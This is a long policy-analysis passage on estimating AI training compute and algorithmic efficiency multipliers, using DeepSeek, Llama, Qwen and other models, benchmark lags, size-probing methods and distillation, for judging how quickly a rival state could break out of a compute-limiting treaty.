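The standard estimate needs two inputs:

C = 6 × N × D

C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of active parameters, and D is the number of training tokens (word fragments). For each token, each active parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust it takes about four more operations. In a mixture-of-experts model, N counts only the parameters that a single token uses.

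The rule's estimates closely match the totals developers have published. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, so the rule gives 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP, and *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists 3.14 × 10^23. For Llama 3.1 405B, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 15.6 trillion tokens and 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, and the rule gives 3.79 × 10^25. The rule tends to give slightly low estimates, especially for training on long documents, because it leaves out attention, the step in which a model compares tokens with each other.

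### DeepSeek-V3

The Chinese developer DeepSeek released its open-weight V3 model in December 2024. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the model has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token, and it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The rule gives a training compute of 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Llama 3.1 405B, which came out five months earlier, took 11.6 times as much compute.

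*How DeepSeek Did It* allows a second estimate. It lists 250 billion operations per token for V3 and 2,448 billion for Llama, slightly higher figures that presumably include attention. Multiplying by the token counts gives 3.7 × 10^24 operations for V3 and 10.3 times as many for Llama.

DeepSeek also published its chip time, which allows a further check. Pre-training took 2.664 million hours on H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips. Spreading 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP over those hours gives about 343 trillion operations per second per chip, or 35% of the H100's 16-bit peak. The higher FLOP total gives 39%. *How Efficient Is DeepSeek V3?*, by Baobao Algorithm Notes, gets 37% from a more detailed formula. Meta reports 38 to 43% for Llama, so DeepSeek's hours are believable.

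They don't determine the total, though. DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which are faster to process, so it could have done more computation in the same hours. A comment on the LessWrong thread *artemium's shortform* assumes 40% utilisation at an 8-bit peak of 1.4 × 10^15 operations per second. That comes to 5.6 × 10^24 FLOP over 2.8 million hours, which would cut the ratio to Llama from 11.6 to 6.7.

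These checks can't rule out that DeepSeek understated both its token count and its hours, because the numbers would still agree with each other. Anyone can count the parameters in a published model, but the weights don't show how much text it was trained on, and the hours come from the same report as the token count. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) partly avoids this problem by assuming 20 tokens of training text per parameter. Its estimates of 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP and 2.5 million hours are close to what DeepSeek reported. That makes the claim plausible, but it is weak evidence about this particular run because developers often train on far more text than that.

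### How much of the gap is real

An efficiency multiplier of 11.6 assumes that V3 and Llama are equally capable. DeepSeek's report gives results from its own tests of the two base models, meaning the models before post-training, and which model did better depends on the test. Llama was very slightly better at predicting the Pile, a standard text collection (0.542 bits per byte against 0.548, where lower is better), and clearly better on a reading test for schoolchildren (74.2 against 67.1). V3 was well ahead on competition mathematics problems (61.6 against 49.0) and on writing short programs (65.2 against 54.9). An analyst who cares about prediction loss would put the multiplier slightly below 11.6, and one who cares about mathematics would put it higher, perhaps much higher.

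Loss and test scores can respond very differently to the same change in training. When DeepSeek trained a large test model to predict two tokens at a time instead of one, its loss was almost unchanged, at 0.657 instead of 0.658, but its programming score rose from 44.5 to 53.7.

The choice of Llama as the reference matters even more. Llama 3.1 405B was a deliberately conservative model, so part of the gap reflects Meta's caution, though it is uncertain how much. Meta writes that it chose a standard dense design, in which every parameter is active for every token, over a mixture of experts because dense models train more stably. It also kept post-training fairly simple. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* uses experiments to estimate that a mixture of experts has about a twofold advantage over an ordinary Transformer, which would leave a factor of 5.8 to explain. The LessWrong comment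 mentions a paper that estimates the advantage at about twentyfold, more than the whole gap, but the commenter finds that hard to believe because the estimate is based on small experiments.

Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B is also dense, but much smaller. It used 394 billion operations per token, only 1.6 times as many as V3, and V3 beat it on most of DeepSeek's tests. If the two had trained on equal amounts of text, V3's multiplier relative to Qwen would be somewhat above 1.6. V3 can therefore have a multiplier of 11.6 or of around 2, depending on which model the analyst compares it with.

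This is harmless as long as the breakout formula uses the same reference throughout. In the example with 20,000 chips, a multiplier of 11.6 shortens the breakout from 723 days to 62 if the analyst worked out the target E* from Llama's recipe. If E* came from a recipe as good as Qwen's, the right multiplier is nearer 1.6 and the breakout takes about 450 days. Combining the target from one recipe with the multiplier for the other would make the breakout estimate wrong by a factor of about seven.

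Release dates call for a correction only if the analyst wants to know whether DeepSeek was ahead of its time. Over the five months between the two releases, the field's recipes would have improved about 1.6-fold at threefold a year and 2.6-fold at tenfold. That leaves V3 between 4.4 and 7.3 times more efficient than a Llama-style recipe that had kept pace. (Dividing by a further two for the mixture of experts would count the same gain twice, because designs like that are part of what drives the trend.)

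### A jump in efficiency, or the next point on the trend

DeepSeek released V3 and, a month later, R1, a reasoning model built on V3. The two models set off an argument about American export controls on chips. According to RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), one side argued that DeepSeek's breakthroughs showed the controls had backfired and that Washington should lift them.

In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei replied in January 2025 that V3 was about what anyone should have expected. He estimated that the cost of training a model of a given quality fell about fourfold a year, so a model as good as Claude 3.5 Sonnet or GPT-4o should by then have cost a quarter to a third as much. He judged V3 worse than those models by the equivalent of about a twofold difference in compute, so it would be on trend if it cost around an eighth as much as American models from a year earlier. He wrote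 that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's", and so placed V3 on the trend at best.

Amodei runs a competitor of DeepSeek and was arguing for tighter controls. He declined to give Claude's exact cost, so nobody outside Anthropic can check the comparison. The trend he describes is in cost, and it seems to include cheaper hardware and better use of it as well as better training methods.

Still, his account is easier to reconcile with the Llama comparison than it looks. If efficiency improves fourfold a year, an 11.6-fold gap represents 21 months of progress, yet V3 came out only five months after Llama. Either DeepSeek had moved ahead of the trend or Llama was more than a year behind the best training methods of its time. Meta's description of its cautious design supports the second explanation, as does Amodei's claim about Claude. V3 is therefore better evidence that a Chinese developer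 had caught up with the trend than that it had moved ahead of it.

The two readings differ less for chip controls, and for a treaty that counts chips, than the argument suggested. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* treats better algorithms as a complement to compute, because developers adopt the new methods and then build bigger models with the chips they have. A rival whose algorithms improve at the trend rate still gets more from each chip every year, whether or not the improvement is called a breakthrough.

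### What the $5.6 million left out

Most of the public argument was about the price of $5.576 million, which DeepSeek calculated by multiplying 2.788 million chip-hours by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. DeepSeek states in its report that this covers only the official training run and excludes earlier research and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data.

The excluded work may have been much larger than the run. Amodei cites reports, which he could not confirm, that DeepSeek had 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, worth about $1 billion. The run used 2,048 chips. Rhodium Group notes that estimates of DeepSeek's stock varied widely, and some of those chips would have been serving users, so nobody can say how many of the other chips were used for research.

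Post-training is the oddest figure DeepSeek reports for V3, at 5,000 of 2.788 million chip-hours. V3 learned part of its reasoning from answers written by an internal version of R1, and the 5,000 hours don't include the chip-hours used to build R1. They probably also leave out failed attempts. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, describes running each post-training stage several times to find good settings. One search, for a single stage of a model smaller than V3, tried four learning rates, each on 256 chips for 36 hours. It used about 37,000 chip-hours, seven times DeepSeek's figure for all of V3's post-training.

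The omissions matter less for a state that already has the recipe, since it can repeat the final run for roughly the published compute.

### The Chinese models of 2026

DeepSeek is still unusually open about pre-training. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives the active parameters and token counts of two models, Pro and Flash, along with the optimiser settings and the techniques that kept training from going wrong. Its account of the training set-up, unlike the V3 report, gives no chip-hours, so the utilisation check is no longer possible. *UberWeb* (2026), a study of training data, lists 36 trillion training tokens for each of Alibaba's smaller Qwen3 models.

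| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Compute by the rule (FLOP) | Tokens per active parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | 39 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | 400 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | 36 trillion | 1.7 × 10^24 | 4,500 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10^24 | 2,460 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 | 670 |

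DeepSeek compares V4-Flash with V3.2, a 2025 descendant of V3 that took at least 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP including its additional training. V4-Flash beat V3.2 on most tests, so its multiplier relative to V3.2 is at least 1.4. That is low for a recipe more than a year newer than V3's, probably because V4-Flash is a small model trained on far more text than is efficient (see the last column). Developers that expect many users train this way because a small model is cheaper to run afterwards, but it takes more training compute to reach a given capability, which lowers the multiplier. A state trying to reach a capability quickly with few chips would choose a different balance, so 1.4 understates the efficiency DeepSeek could achieve in a breakout.

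V4-Pro used a quarter of Llama's compute and scored far higher, so the division shows only that its multiplier relative to Llama is above 3.9. This lower bound is below the figure for V3. Estimating the multiplier itself would require a reference model of about the same capability as V4-Pro.

DeepSeek published a better comparison in September. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that the base version of V4.1-Flash matches the base version of V4-Pro with far fewer active parameters, which DeepSeek partly credits to better selection of training data. If training V4.1-Flash took the same compute as training V4-Flash (an illustrative assumption), its multiplier relative to V4-Pro would be 3.9. A large gain from data would fit Patel and Han's experiments.

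The same method applies to Moonshot AI's Kimi, Zhipu's GLM and Xiaomi's MiMo. Their open weights reveal N, but D has to come from the developer. Kimi and GLM would be useful to compare with each other and with DeepSeek, because DeepSeek rates V4-Pro about level with Kimi-K2.6 and GLM-5.1 on public tests of agents, programs that carry out long tasks with tools. With token counts for all three models, the ratios of their training compute would give their relative efficiency on that kind of work.

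### Reinforcement learning and synthetic data

The rule covers pre-training, and developers now do a good deal of work after that. In reinforcement learning (RL), a model writes many answers to each problem and training strengthens the patterns behind the successful ones. Generating a token takes about 2 × N operations and training on it about 6 × N, so a rough estimate is

C(RL) = 8 × N × steps × problems per step × answers per problem × tokens per answer

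*Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling* (2026) gives every number needed to estimate training compute. Its model has 3 billion active parameters and trained for 200 steps, with 128 problems per step, eight answers per problem and at most 160,000 tokens per answer. Those steps took at most 8 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly a thousandth of the compute needed to pre-train a model of that size on 36 trillion tokens.

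For the large models, most of the inputs are missing. According to the V4 report, DeepSeek trained more than ten specialist models with RL, in areas such as mathematics and coding, and trained one final model to imitate them all. The report names the algorithm but gives neither the number of steps nor the chip-hours. DeepSeek disclosed a little more for V3.2. RL ran for thousands of steps, and *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) puts the compute budget for post-training at more than 10% of the pre-training budget.

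Outsiders can sometimes estimate a missing figure by running the published model themselves. *MoE Proxy Models for Low-Cost Failure Reproduction and Diagnosis* (2026) measured one RL step on V3.2 at about 50 minutes on 512 processors, or 427 processor-hours. An illustrative 3,000 steps would take 1.3 million processor-hours, nearly half as many as V3's pre-training. The comparison is crude, since the processors differ and DeepSeek may have used much shorter answers or larger batches. Generating text also leaves a chip's arithmetic units idle much of the time, so RL's share of the FLOP would be lower than its share of the hours. Still, both this estimate and DeepSeek's own figure of more than 10% suggest that the compute used after pre-training is no longer negligible.

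If RL added 50% to the pretraining compute, an analyst who used only the 6ND rule would overstate the multiplier by 50%. The error partly cancels if the reference model also has undisclosed RL compute. Comparing base models avoids the problem, but the finished models are the ones relevant to a treaty.

Synthetic data, text that a model writes to train other models, usually takes less compute. Generating a trillion tokens with a model the size of V4-Pro would take about 10^23 FLOP, or 1% of V4-Pro's pre-training compute. If the developer threw away nine drafts for every one it kept, the figure would be 10%. Which model wrote the text is a larger uncertainty. A developer that trains on the outputs of a stronger foreign model benefits from compute it didn't use itself, so its multiplier looks higher than it would be in a secret project without access to that model.

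*DeepSeek-V3.2* also attributes the model's narrower world knowledge, compared with leading closed models, to "fewer total training FLOPs". DeepSeek had some incentive to blame its chips, but the statement is at least inconsistent with training methods so efficient that compute no longer mattered.

### Whether disclosure would survive a treaty

Chinese developers publish today because open models win users and influence, and nobody treats their token counts as military information. Under a treaty, foreign governments would use those numbers in their breakout estimates. If the treaty also restricted research, as the draft by Scher and colleagues does, governments would have another reason to discourage publishing detailed recipes, because these help every reader catch up. An analyst should expect the reports to become less detailed, probably soonest on the methods that matter most.

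A state could gain by misreporting its efficiency in either direction. It would want to look inefficient if it planned to cheat, so that others believed they had months to respond, or if it was bargaining for a larger allowance of chips. A state that wanted others to give up on chip limits would prefer to look efficient. The reaction to V3 shows that a single low number can strengthen the case against limits considerably, even when the report containing it honestly states what the number leaves out.

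A developer could easily lie about its efficiency by misreporting the number of training tokens. The apparent multiplier is inversely proportional to the stated token count, so halving the count doubles the multiplier. If V3 had really trained on 29.6 trillion tokens, twice the stated number, its multiplier relative to Llama would be 5.8 instead of 11.6. Counting the parameters in the published weights would not reveal the difference.

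Chip inspections would make some of these lies harder. A developer can't credibly claim more FLOP than its declared chips could have performed, which limits how inefficient it can pretend to be. If it claims fewer than it used, it would have to explain what the chips were doing for the remaining hours. The compute accounting that Scher and Thiergart propose for finding forbidden runs would therefore also be a check on published training figures, at least for models trained at declared sites.

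Inspections would not help against a developer that accurately described an old recipe and kept its new one secret, which companies already have commercial reasons to do. For example, an analyst relying on the V4 report would have had no sign of the gain from better data that the V4.1-Flash report described a few months later. The multiplier from a rival's latest publication, corrected for any compute the publication left out, is best treated as a minimum for the rival's current efficiency.

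## Inferring efficiency from benchmark scores and queries to a model

Some developers release a model but reveal almost nothing about how they trained it. An analyst can still test such a model by downloading its weights, if they are public, or by paying for access through an API, the interface through which developers sell a model's answers. Standard tests show how capable the model is, and specially chosen questions give a rough idea of its size. These tests don't require the developer's cooperation, but they also don't measure the efficiency multiplier directly.

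### Why a score alone is not enough

A benchmark score depends on effective compute, *a* × C, so a huge run with a mediocre recipe and a small run with an excellent one can produce the same score. The score determines the product but not the two factors, which statisticians call an identification problem. The analyst can recover *a* only by finding C some other way.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score, shows how much the multiplier depends on C. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 scores 148.2, slightly above Grok 4 (147.4) and slightly below GPT-5 (150.0). Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train, GPT-5 6.6 × 10^25 and Grok 4 5 × 10^26. Kimi's multiplier is therefore about 86 relative to Grok 4 and about 11 relative to GPT-5. Epoch labels its compute estimates for GPT-5 and Grok 4 "speculative" and gives none for GPT-5.5, Claude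 Opus 4.7 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, so nobody outside the companies that built them can do the same calculation for these leading models of spring 2026.

A chip declaration that inspectors trust would help by setting a maximum for C. Suppose a rival declares 20,000 H100-equivalents and could have spent at most 90 days on a training run (illustrative figures, as in the earlier example). At 40% utilisation, the run used no more than 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP. If the model performs as well as one that the reference recipe produces with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, *a* is at least 3.2.

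Undeclared chips would make this estimate too high, because hidden compute affects it in the same way as higher efficiency. Suppose the rival trained on 20,000 declared chips and 20,000 hidden ones, with a multiplier of 1.5. An analyst who knows only about the declared chips would estimate *a* = 3. If the rival used the same 40,000 chips for a breakout, the analyst's forecast of 241 days would still be right, since doubling *a* makes up for halving R. The errors don't cancel in an open breakout on a much larger stock. With 400,000 declared chips, the analyst would expect a breakout in 12 days, but it would take 23 with the hidden chips included. The mistake also matters for enforcement, because hidden chips violate the treaty and a better training recipe might not.

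### Turning a lag into a multiplier

Published comparisons often report a lag, the number of months by which one group of models trails another. To convert a lag into a ratio of effective compute, the analyst needs the growth rates of physical compute and algorithmic efficiency. Suppose, again for illustration, that the physical compute behind frontier models grows fivefold a year and efficiency threefold. Effective compute then grows 15-fold a year, and a lag of L months corresponds to a ratio of 15^(L/12), or about 2.5 for four months.

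Now suppose the rival used a tenth as much physical compute as the developer of the current frontier model. If their recipes were equally efficient, the rival's effective compute would be ten times lower, but it is only 2.5 times lower. The rival's recipe must therefore be about four times (10 / 2.5) as efficient as the frontier developer's.

Other plausible inputs give very different answers. The table keeps the rival's compute at a tenth and varies the lag and the growth rates.

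| Lag | Compute 3-fold, efficiency 2-fold a year | Compute 5-fold, efficiency 3-fold | Compute 5-fold, efficiency 10-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 5.5 | 4.1 | 2.7 |
| 6 months | 4.1 | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| 8 months | 3.0 | 1.6 | 0.7 |

Faster growth makes the rival look less efficient, because each month of lag represents more effective compute. In the bottom right corner of the table, the rival's recipe is worse than the frontier developer's. If the target E* in the breakout formula assumes the current frontier recipe, the breakout time falls from 723 days to about 130 at the highest multiplier in the table and rises to about 980 at the lowest. An error in the compute share matters just as much. If the rival used a fifth of the frontier's compute instead of a tenth, every multiplier halves.

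The analyst can avoid assuming an efficiency growth rate by comparing the rival's model with the older model it has matched. In the four-month example, the current model used 1.7 times as much compute as the older one, so the rival's multiplier relative to the older recipe is 5.8. E* would then also have to assume the older recipe.

### Measured lags

Most of the leading open-weight models are now Chinese, so the lag between open and closed models often serves as a proxy for China's lag behind the United States. This proxy is imperfect because Alibaba keeps its largest Qwen models closed.

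For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model and found the last date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The average lag was four months. This rule favors open models, because one counts as having caught up if it wins in just 5% of the resampled datasets that Epoch uses to measure uncertainty. When Epoch instead required the open model to have a higher central score, the lag rose to six months.

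The average score gap was 8 points, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11. OpenAI took eight and a half months to improve by that much, from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-5.5 in April 2026. One company's releases are a rough measure of the frontier's pace, but the same dataset can evidently support a lag of four, six or eight and a half months. At 15-fold growth and a tenth of the compute, these lags give multipliers of 4.1, 2.6 and 1.5.

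*How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports a shorter lag, using the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. Zhipu's GLM-5.2, released in June, matched GPT-5.4, which had come out 3.4 months earlier. This method measures the lag only on the day a model comes out, while Epoch's daily average also includes the weeks before a better open model is released.

Government institutes have published estimates of how far some models lag behind others in cyber capabilities. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro with earlier closed models. One test had 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a software flaw, and gave each model five attempts per task. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months before it, and V4-Pro did about as well as Claude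 Opus 4.5, released five months before it.

In the other test, a model has to attack simulated networks without help. The main task is a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which came out nearly seven months earlier, and V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was not a frontier model for cyber even when it was new. AISI gives this test less weight because it has few networks, and because a model that stalls may lack either hacking skill or the ability to follow a long plan. A breakout analyst might care more about this one, since sustained independent work is closer to what a treaty would be meant to prevent. At 15-fold growth, changing the lag from four months to seven lowers the estimated multiplier from 4.1 to 2.1.

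AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), later tested Moonshot's Kimi K3. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, K3 beat GLM-5.2 on offensive cyber tasks but was far behind the leading American models. The institutes used ExploitBench, which scores how far a model gets towards a working exploit on 41 vulnerabilities in Chrome's JavaScript engine. The leading American models averaged 76.2%, and K3 could not complete the hardest levels. To convert that gap into months, an analyst would need the scores of older American models on the same test.

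Two more recent measurements also give longer lags than Epoch's general figure. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag on cyber tasks at six to seven months as of October 2026, with GLM-5.3 the best open model. The lag is about seven months on a test of understanding photographs of partly assembled IKEA furniture. A rival can therefore have a lower apparent multiplier for the skills most relevant to a treaty than for general benchmarks.

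### Estimating the size of a closed model

One possible way to estimate C for a closed model is to estimate its number of parameters from its answers. Two researchers tried this in 2026, and both methods rely on the model's memory. A model can work out the answer to a mathematics problem, but it has to store a fact such as the year an obscure bridge opened, and storing facts takes parameters.

Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, wrote 1,400 factual questions in seven levels of difficulty. The easy ones cover common knowledge, and the hard ones ask for things like the founding dates of little-known institutions or the specialisms of rarely cited computer scientists. Li put them to 93 open-weight models of known size, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, and fitted the line

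A = 0.159 × log₁₀(N) + constant

where A is the share of correct answers, averaged over the levels, and N is the number of parameters. A tenfold increase in size adds about 16 percentage points. Reading the line backwards converts a closed model's score into a size.

To check the method, Li left out each open model in turn and predicted its size from the others. The median error was a factor of 1.5, and the 90% prediction interval extended a factor of 3.2 either side of the estimate. GPT-5.5 answered 82.6% of the questions correctly, which gives an estimate of 4.7 trillion parameters, with an interval of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. The fitted line is poorly supported for models that large, because only two of the calibration sizes are a trillion parameters or more.

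A model that refuses to answer also looks smaller than it is. By this method Claude Opus 4.6 has 1.3 trillion parameters and the later Opus 4.8 only 236 billion. Li attributes the drop to more frequent refusals and treats the figures for such models as lower bounds.

These results come from a revised version. The first version, from April, put GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion parameters, a figure that circulated widely on Twitter. Sturb and LawrenceC (2026), in *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, reran the code and found two serious problems. The code rounded negative scores up to zero, contrary to the paper's description, which raised the scores of small models that guessed a lot. About 9% of the questions were also ambiguous or had wrong answers. Correcting both problems reduced the estimates for the top closed models from about 10 trillion parameters to 1.5 trillion. Sturb and LawrenceC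 don't trust the 1.5 trillion estimate either, and present it as evidence that the method is too sensitive to choices about scoring and questions.

Li, the chief scientist of a company that makes AI assistants, accepted the criticisms and replied that AI agents had produced the paper and code in about four days. Li also listed estimates of GPT-5.5's size under ten combinations of settings, which ranged from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion parameters, and concluded that the method "cannot reliably estimate the parameter counts of closed-source models". The revised version doesn't penalise wrong answers and removes 89 faulty questions, but the top of its interval for GPT-5.5 is still ten times the bottom.

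One of Li's findings passed every check that Sturb and LawrenceC made, namely that models from 2026 recall no more obscure facts than models of the same size from 2023. But scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, rose by about 2 percentage points a month among open models of the same size. An analyst could use both kinds of test on a rival's model. If it reasons much better than others with the same factual knowledge, it probably had either a better recipe or much more training per parameter. The analyst would again need to know C to tell which.

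*Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) estimates a model's size from how well it recalls famous texts such as *Hamlet*, the Bible and the US Constitution. Nearly every developer trains on these, so differences in recall should mostly reflect size. The method gives the model short fragments of 37 such texts, at six different lengths, and asks for the next word. Testing one model takes 123,000 queries, including some on a few obscure texts for comparison. A statistical procedure reduces the results to one number, which Nikolić calibrated on 19 dense models with 8 to 405 billion parameters. When Nikolić left each model out of the calibration in turn and predicted its size, every prediction was within a factor of two of the true size.

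Most large models are now mixtures of experts, and Nikolić claims only a lower bound for these. The bound is either half the calibrated estimate or the size of the largest dense model that the tested model clearly beats at recall, whichever is higher. On 16 mixture-of-experts models of known size, the bound never exceeded the true size, but it ranged from 11% to 86% of it. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Pro has a trillion parameters, and its bound was 111 billion. The bound for Alibaba's closed Qwen3.6-Max is 104 billion. If the same range applied, its true size could be from about 120 billion to 950 billion.

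The two methods give consistent results for GPT-5.4. Nikolić's lower bound is 111 billion parameters, and Li's interval begins at 334 billion. Both methods assume that the developer isn't trying to hide the model's size. Nikolić warns that a developer could train a model to forget famous texts, which would make it look smaller. An analyst would then underestimate C and overestimate the rival's efficiency.

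### Why size does not give training compute

Even an exact parameter count would not be enough to estimate training compute. The 6ND rule requires the number of active parameters, but in mixture-of-experts models factual recall follows the total more closely. The ratio of total to active parameters varies between models. It is 33 in DeepSeek-V4-Pro but only six in one of Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 models. The rule also requires the number of training tokens, which neither method reveals.

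Suppose an analyst uses a knowledge test to estimate that a rival's model has a trillion total parameters, with the same 3.2-fold error in each direction. If the model has between 6 and 33 times as many total parameters as active ones, and the developer trained it on 15 to 36 trillion tokens, the rule gives anything from 9 × 10^23 to 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. The estimate would reach either end only if all three errors were in the same direction. But even if the analyst treats them as independent 90% ranges, the compute estimate spans a factor of about 20, and dividing by it gives an efficiency multiplier that is at least as uncertain.

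A model's size does not reflect the compute used for reinforcement learning, because this training changes the values of existing parameters without adding new ones. OpenAI sells "Pro" versions of several models, which probably have stronger post-training and spend longer on each answer. For GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, the Pro version scores only about one percentage point higher than the ordinary version on Li's questions.

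A model's wrong answers give some information about its training history. Independently trained models almost never invent the same false answer to an obscure question, whereas versions of one model often do. Li therefore measures how often two models gave the same wrong answer to the questions they both got wrong. For models from different companies, the median is zero. For DeepSeek-V3 and V3.1 it is 23%, and for V3.1 and V3.2 it is 33%, which fits further training of the same base model. Zhipu seems to alternate between small updates and complete retraining. If a rival's latest model shares many errors with the previous one, the analyst can infer that the developer didn't do a new pre-training run, which helps to bound C. However, the samples are small, often a few dozen questions or fewer.

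Price and output speed are weaker clues. A model with fewer active parameters usually produces text faster on the same chip, so speed can help estimate the parameter count used in the 6ND rule. But speed also depends on the chip, the number of users it serves at once and the precision of the arithmetic. Li puts the uncertainty of such estimates at more than a factor of two. Treaty inspections could reduce this uncertainty by establishing which chips serve the model.

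Price depends on all of this and on the company's commercial strategy. At the developers' advertised prices, AISI calculated that a 100-million-token attack run would cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. V4-Pro has more than twice as many parameters as GLM-5, an earlier model in the GLM series, yet costs about a fortieth as much to run as GLM-5.2. An analyst who inferred size from price would have ranked the two incorrectly.

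### Distillation

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. As with other synthetic data, the student's calculated multiplier is too high because its C leaves out the teacher's compute. If the analyst calculates a multiplier of 4 and a foreign teacher accounts for half of it, the rival's own recipe has a multiplier of 2.

Many people suspect Chinese developers of relying on distillation. One commenter on the critique of Li's paper called this a "long held belief" and asked whether size estimates could test it. The Decoder raises distillation as a possible reason for Kimi K3's weakness at cyber exploits. This is plausible, because a model trained on another model's outputs learns mostly what those outputs contain, and developers often train public models to refuse to write exploits. But a model given little practice at writing exploits would have the same weakness.

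Shared wrong answers offer a partial test, and the overlaps found so far aren't unique to Chinese developers. Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5 Pro both got 22 of the rare-fact questions wrong and gave the same false answer to about seven of them. Grok 4 and GPT-5, both American, gave the same false answer to about eight of the 21 they both got wrong. Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 shares 36 to 50% of its errors with each of four models from different companies, which suggests that Baidu trained it on text from several sources. Li notes that neither the Kimi nor the Grok overlap is large enough to rule out an innocent explanation. For example, the web now contains a lot of text written by popular models, and every developer collects it.

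How much distillation matters to a breakout estimate depends on the capability the rival is trying to reach. Most of the draft treaties would let countries keep running existing models, so a rival trying to match those models could keep learning from them, and the multiplier that includes distillation is the right one. For a capability beyond every current model, there is no model to distill from, so the analyst should use the lower multiplier for the rival's own recipe. If testing can't separate the effect of distillation from that of the recipe, the calculated multiplier is an upper limit on the recipe's multiplier.

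### Test-specific training, saturation and unreleased models

Developers can practise on public benchmarks, and Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private ones. *How far behind are open models* estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. Doubling a four-month lag to eight would reduce the multiplier in the earlier example from 4.1 to 1.6. Private tests can also be biased, because the people who run them often use outside hosting companies to keep the questions secret, and if a host runs an open model badly, the gap looks larger than it is.

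Easy tests also shrink the measured gap. Once two models answer nearly every question correctly, the score can't show which is better, and a rival that is well behind appears to have caught up. AISI partly guards against this by sorting its tasks into four levels of difficulty. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on all four, and still did when AISI used its full set of 96 tasks and allowed 20 times as many tokens.

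Finally, nobody outside a company can test a model it hasn't released. Leading American developers sometimes hold back their most capable models, so the true frontier may be further ahead than any public index shows. The estimated lag would then be too short and the rival's estimated multiplier too high. A rival can also hold models back, which would make its estimated multiplier too low. If its public model uses a six-month-old recipe, its current recipe is already about 1.7 times more efficient if efficiency grows threefold a year, or 3.2 times if it grows tenfold.

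## What intelligence services and insiders could reveal

When a developer keeps its best training recipe secret, published reports and tests of released models are out of date. An analyst would have to learn about the recipe through spies, intercepted messages, hacked computers, business records or insiders who decide to talk.

### The traces a new method leaves

Research that needs fewer chips is easier to hide. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Peter Barnett of MIRI listed 36 pre-training innovations that Meta and DeepSeek used in five models, the latest being Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, he used the original paper to estimate the total FLOP of its experiments and the combined peak speed of the chips. About half the innovations needed less peak speed than eight H100s provide, and about half needed less total compute than GPT-2's training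 run, roughly 10^21 FLOP.

A cluster of eight H100s draws about as much power as an electric shower, and the strictest draft treaty would leave clusters twice that size unmonitored. At 40% utilisation, eight H100s perform 10^21 FLOP in under four days. They could repeat every experiment in the 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer in about three and a half hours. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) knows of no method that could reliably find all clusters of this size.

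The sample probably understates how much hardware research needs now. Barnett counted only the experiments in the paper that introduced each method, which leaves out failed attempts and later tests on bigger models. The sample also omits post-training and anything the closed laboratories kept secret. The amount of hardware used to develop new methods has grown 2.1-fold a year, and if that continues, the median innovation in 2028 will need about 1,000 H100s. But most of these researchers had plenty of chips and little reason to use fewer, and under a cap they could run smaller experiments and abandon bad ideas sooner. Even 1,000 H100-equivalents is only a tenth of what satellites can reliably find.

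Hiding gets harder when researchers need to confirm that an idea works in a large model, since small experiments can mislead. Suppose a covert project wants to test its recipe with a hundredth of the compute in the earlier breakout example, or 5 × 10^24 FLOP (an illustrative choice). The test would take 145 days on 1,000 H100-equivalents or about two weeks on 10,000, but satellites might spot a site big enough for 10,000. The project could instead skip the test and begin its main run with a recipe it has tried only on small models. Its researchers then wouldn't know their multiplier at full scale, so a spy couldn't learn it from them.

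### Hiring, purchases and silence

Scher lists eight mechanisms against covert projects, in rough order of priority, from whistleblowers down to sting operations. He chose them to detect or prevent forbidden research. Finding out how much the research has achieved is harder, and some of the eight would help little with that.

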